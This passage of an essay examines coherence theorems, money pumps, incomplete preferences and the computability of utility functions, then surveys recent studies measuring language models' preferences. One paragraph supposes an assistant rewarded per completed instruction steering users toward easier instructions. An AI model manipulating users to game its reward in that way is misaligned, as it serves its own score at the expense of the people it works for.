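The second claim is true of any system whose policy is computable and involves no randomness. To prove it, we define the utility of an infinite history as

u = m₁/2 + m₂/4 + m₃/8 + …,

where mₜ is 1 if the action at step t is the one the policy would select at that point, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can compute u to within 2⁻ⁿ by running the policy for the first n steps and comparing actions. The highest possible utility is 1, and a history reaches it only if every action matches. The policy therefore gets 1 in every environment, and any policy that has some chance of acting differently gets less than 1 on average.

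For example, if the system always answers "no", a history in which it answers "yes" once, at step 3, has utility 7/8. If a system uses random numbers, the same proof works when we count them among its observations.

The first two claims differ only for agents that no computer could run, such as one that always answers correctly when asked whether a program halts. Some utility function ranks each of this agent's answers above the wrong answer, but if that function were computable, it could be used to solve the halting problem.

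The policy-matching function doesn't support the third claim. Its program contains the policy's whole program, so the only way to find out which action it ranks highest is to run the policy. It has the same form as one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, in which a person values doing exactly what they do at each moment. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits a similar argument to the researcher Rohin Shah and concludes that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour.

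The theorems about coherent preferences rule out behaviour only if we decide what the options are before we look at the behaviour. Suppose a tourist with €10 pays €1 to swap a ticket to Amsterdam for one to Bangkok, €1 to swap that for one to Cardiff, and €1 to swap back to Amsterdam. If an option is a ticket together with an amount of money, the tourist has ranked Amsterdam with €7 above Amsterdam with €10, and no utility function that favours more money fits these trades. But if an option is a whole history, the policy-matching function gives these trades the highest possible utility.

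The second description is sometimes right. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace points out that passengers who pay an airline and end up back at home don't think they have lost out, because they wanted the trip.

### Will losses make AI systems coherent?

Yudkowsky's argument avoids this problem by starting with things the agent wants more of. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange, and likes both fruits. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because another available strategy, never trading, would have left her with 3 more apples and just as many oranges.

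Alice's trades don't fit any consistent exchange rate between apples and oranges. She first gave up four apples per orange, then accepted two or three apples per orange. According to Yudkowsky, either we can describe any agent's trades by consistent relative values, or the agent could have rearranged them and ended up with more. A capable AI system would notice such waste and correct it, or its developers would. After enough corrections, it would behave as if it had a utility function. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes this as the kind of result coherence theorems establish.

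Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But a powerful system may still look coherent if its remaining inconsistencies are too subtle for people to find.

Yudkowsky also notes that the rule about exchange rates can fail when options are large compared with the budget. Suppose Robert can save three children, three pensioners, or one of each. Saving one of each isn't dominated, because each alternative saves nobody from one of the groups. But no fixed relative value of children and pensioners makes it the best choice. Saving three children is better if a child counts at least as much as a pensioner, and saving three pensioners is better otherwise. Robert could still be maximising a different kind of utility function, such as the smaller of the numbers of children and pensioners saved.

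The main objection concerns completeness. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker start from axioms about preferences and don't mention losing trades. Showing that an agent that avoids losses must satisfy the axioms takes a separate argument for each axiom, and Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) supplies them. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that Gustafsson first argues for completeness and then relies on it to argue for transitivity, independence and continuity. If the first argument fails, the others don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

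In that argument, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam but can't compare either with Bangkok. She has a ticket to Cardiff, and someone offers to swap it for one to Bangkok. Since she doesn't prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, she may accept. She may then accept an offer to swap Bangkok for Amsterdam for the same reason. She would then have a ticket to Amsterdam when she could have kept the one to Cardiff.

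The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that her preferences allow these trades but don't require them. She can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up Cardiff, she refuses Amsterdam and goes to Bangkok. This rule never makes her choose an option she likes less than another available one, and her preferences remain incomplete. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that agents who follow a rule of this kind avoid both the money pumps that their preferences would force them into and those that their preferences merely permit.

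### Replies to Thornley's objection

Gustafsson thinks that a rational choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. The traveller's rule breaks this principle, because whether she accepts Amsterdam depends on a ticket she no longer has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rule's success is a reason to doubt the principle. They also point out that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will be like. A system that remembers its earlier choices can follow the traveller's rule whether or not the rule is rational.

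The rule depends on knowing which offers are coming. If the traveller gives up Cardiff for Bangkok and the airline then cancels the Bangkok flight, Amsterdam may be all that is left. But someone with complete preferences could have the same bad luck, so it would not be a sign of incoherence.

Another reply is that the traveller behaves as if her preferences were complete. If she swaps Cardiff for Bangkok and then refuses Amsterdam, an observer could say that she ranks Bangkok first, Cardiff second and Amsterdam third. That ranking fits these trades, but it may not predict her next ones, because she could just as well keep her Cardiff ticket next time. Treating Cardiff and Bangkok as tied doesn't help either. She would then prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam and always trade Amsterdam for Bangkok, but she may turn Bangkok down if she starts with a ticket to Amsterdam. So a utility function can describe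 each of her trips after the fact, but no single function predicts them all.

Grace's article defends the weaker conclusion that coherence arguments imply a pressure on agents towards goal-directed behaviour. That seems right for an agent that keeps losing things it wants, like Alice. But it doesn't show that the pressure leads to a complete ranking, since the traveller has stopped losing things and has no further reason to change.

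Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Camara's theorem, which shows that an agent with limited computing time may do better by leaving its violations of the axioms uncorrected. They add that expected utility theory is little help in predicting which goals a system will have. To predict a system's behaviour, they suggest looking instead at how developers train it, what is economically competitive, and what its computing resources allow.

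Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that designers may want to avoid complete preferences. If an assistant gets a reward for each instruction it carries out and maximises the total over all its conversations, it has a reason to persuade users to give it easier instructions. They suggest a different kind of preference, based on a proposal of Thornley's. The assistant would rank any two futures in which it received the same instructions at the same times, but it wouldn't compare futures with different instructions. It would still try to do each task well, but would have no consistent tendency to steer users towards particular tasks. They say it remains unclear how to build such preferences into large systems.

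### What computability adds to the debate

If correction does lead to complete and transitive preferences, a computable utility function can usually represent them. In the settings covered by the earlier theorems, such a function exists as long as an algorithm can confirm every strict preference, though preferences over gambles must meet further conditions.

But if an agent's preferences are incomplete, an algorithm may be able to confirm each of them even though no computable utility function respects them all, as we saw with the trios. Correcting such an agent by giving it a computable utility function would reverse or erase infinitely many of its preferences. If only finitely many changed, we could use a table to correct the function's values on the affected trios. The result would be a computable utility function that respects every preference, which is impossible.

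Even without a computable utility function, the agent can avoid trading itself into a worse position by accepting a swap only when it confirms, within a time limit, that the new option is better. Each swap is then an improvement, so no series of swaps can leave it worse off than when it started. It will miss some good swaps that it can't confirm in time. No program could accept every improvement and refuse everything else, because such a program would decide all the agent's strict preferences. Those preferences would then have a computable completion, and they don't have one.

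These examples matter less for a system that always answers "the first", "the second", "equally good" or "no comparison" in finite time. If its answers are consistent, its preferences are decidable, and an algorithm can fill the gaps left by "no comparison" by inserting options into a ranking one at a time. Computability is then no reason to doubt that the system could have a utility function, but it is also no reason to expect the system to fill its gaps, or to fill them in any particular way.

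### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers have begun to test the third and fourth claims on language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

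They then fitted a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone devised in the 1920s. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and each choice depends on fresh random draws from these distributions. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1/2, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

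More capable models' preferences fitted this formula better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also offered gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The larger the model, the closer its utility for a gamble was to the average utility of the gamble's outcomes.

Two further experiments concerned the fourth claim. In the first, linear formulas estimated an outcome's fitted utility from a language model's internal activity, and the estimates were better for larger models. This shows that the activity contains this information, but not that the language model uses it to choose. In the second, Mazeika and colleagues asked language models open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

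### Did the questions create the preferences?

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't indicate that it values the options equally or that it has no ranking of them. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with a four-point scale that required a preference, and GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When the scale had a fifth point for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

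*Mind the Gap* (2026) found that 24 models answered questions about their values with "equal preference" or "depends" between 48.2% and 100% of the time when those answers were allowed. "Equal preference" suggests a tie, which a utility function can represent. "Depends" looks more like a gap in the model's preferences, or a request for more information. Either way, forced choices make the preferences look more complete than they are.

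Forced choices can also reflect the order of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found almost no cycles, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. But many models favoured one position even when the two options were identical. Gemma 4 scored 0 out of 1 on the test for this. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, removes a constant position bias, but can make a model that always answers "A" look indifferent between the options.

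### Is one utility function enough?

Fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is a weak test, so Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the options. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model with one stable ranking should choose a more desirable version of an outcome at least as often as a less desirable one.

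Across 16 model configurations, this happened in only 59.5% of cases on average. The same models picked the better version 97.3% of the time when comparing two versions directly, so failure to identify the better version doesn't explain the low rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, reasoning before answering helped, but the largest model wasn't the most consistent.

| Model | Consistent cases without reasoning | With reasoning |
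|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because a whole series of seven versions fails if a model chooses one version 10 times out of 20 and the next version 9 times. Curves without reversals still fitted the results closely, with an average R² of 0.93 out of 1. The models therefore seem to roughly follow a ranking, with many small departures.

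Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, measured how often 20 models' preferences among three options formed a cycle, and found that consistency does improve with capability. The two findings can both be true because three unrelated tasks usually differ a lot in how much a model favours them, while neighbouring versions of one outcome differ only slightly, so small errors matter more.

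Some inconsistencies don't look like small errors. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

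Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each of which is consistent. Suppose a model has three rankings, from best to worst: ABC, BCA and CAB. If it follows each a third of the time, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted the answers better than a single ranking. However, OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings for city populations, where there is one right answer. Some of the rankings may therefore reflect confusion about facts instead of competing values.

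Chawla and colleagues' statistical test also doesn't rule out the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used. The test checks whether a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This rule holds when the random part of utility has the same distribution for every option, but Thurstone's formula allows different variances. If A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, then A beats B almost every time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 93% of the time. That breaks the rule even though A has the highest average and C the lowest. The cycle with the athlete is stronger evidence because the formula can't produce a cycle of majority choices.

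Another test is whether the amounts of money in a model's answers are consistent with each other. If someone would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a chair, they should pay $20 to swap the chair for the lamp. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate such amounts from people's descriptions of what they wanted, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. Because the models were judging people's preferences, the result is more relevant to using models as advisers than to what the models themselves prefer.

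### Do the preferences affect what models do?

Wang and colleagues made the models carry out the tasks they chose, so the choices had at least one real consequence. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgements or product recommendations. Most preferred questions designed to show what models write when they can write about anything. More capable models were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task than of a creative one.

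Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affected their effort. They first fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

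Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. The models could do better, since work written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. So a utility function that predicts choices between outcomes very well may be useless for predicting how hard a model will work for them. This counts against one version of the fourth claim, in which a single set of utilities determines everything the model does. The model might still use utilities when it compares options directly.

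### Why these measurements can't settle computability

Every finite, consistent record of preferences fits some computable utility function. Whether the fit on 500 outcomes is perfect or poor, it is therefore no evidence about whether a model's preferences are computable in general. Testing the fit on new pairs drawn from the same 500 outcomes doesn't help.

Suppose a language model could accept descriptions of any length, so that the list of outcomes never ended. We can say that it prefers x to y if it chooses x more than half the time, averaged over both orders of presenting them. Because we know how the model works, an algorithm can compute this probability by running the model's calculations, and so can confirm every strict preference. The preferences are complete by definition, with a tie at exactly one half. If they are also transitive over the endless list, then by the theorem for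 numbered lists they have a computable utility function. No finite experiment can establish that they are transitive everywhere, though one clear cycle would show that they are not.

Actual language models have a maximum prompt length, so they can compare only finitely many outcomes. If their preferences are complete and transitive, a large enough table of utilities can represent them.
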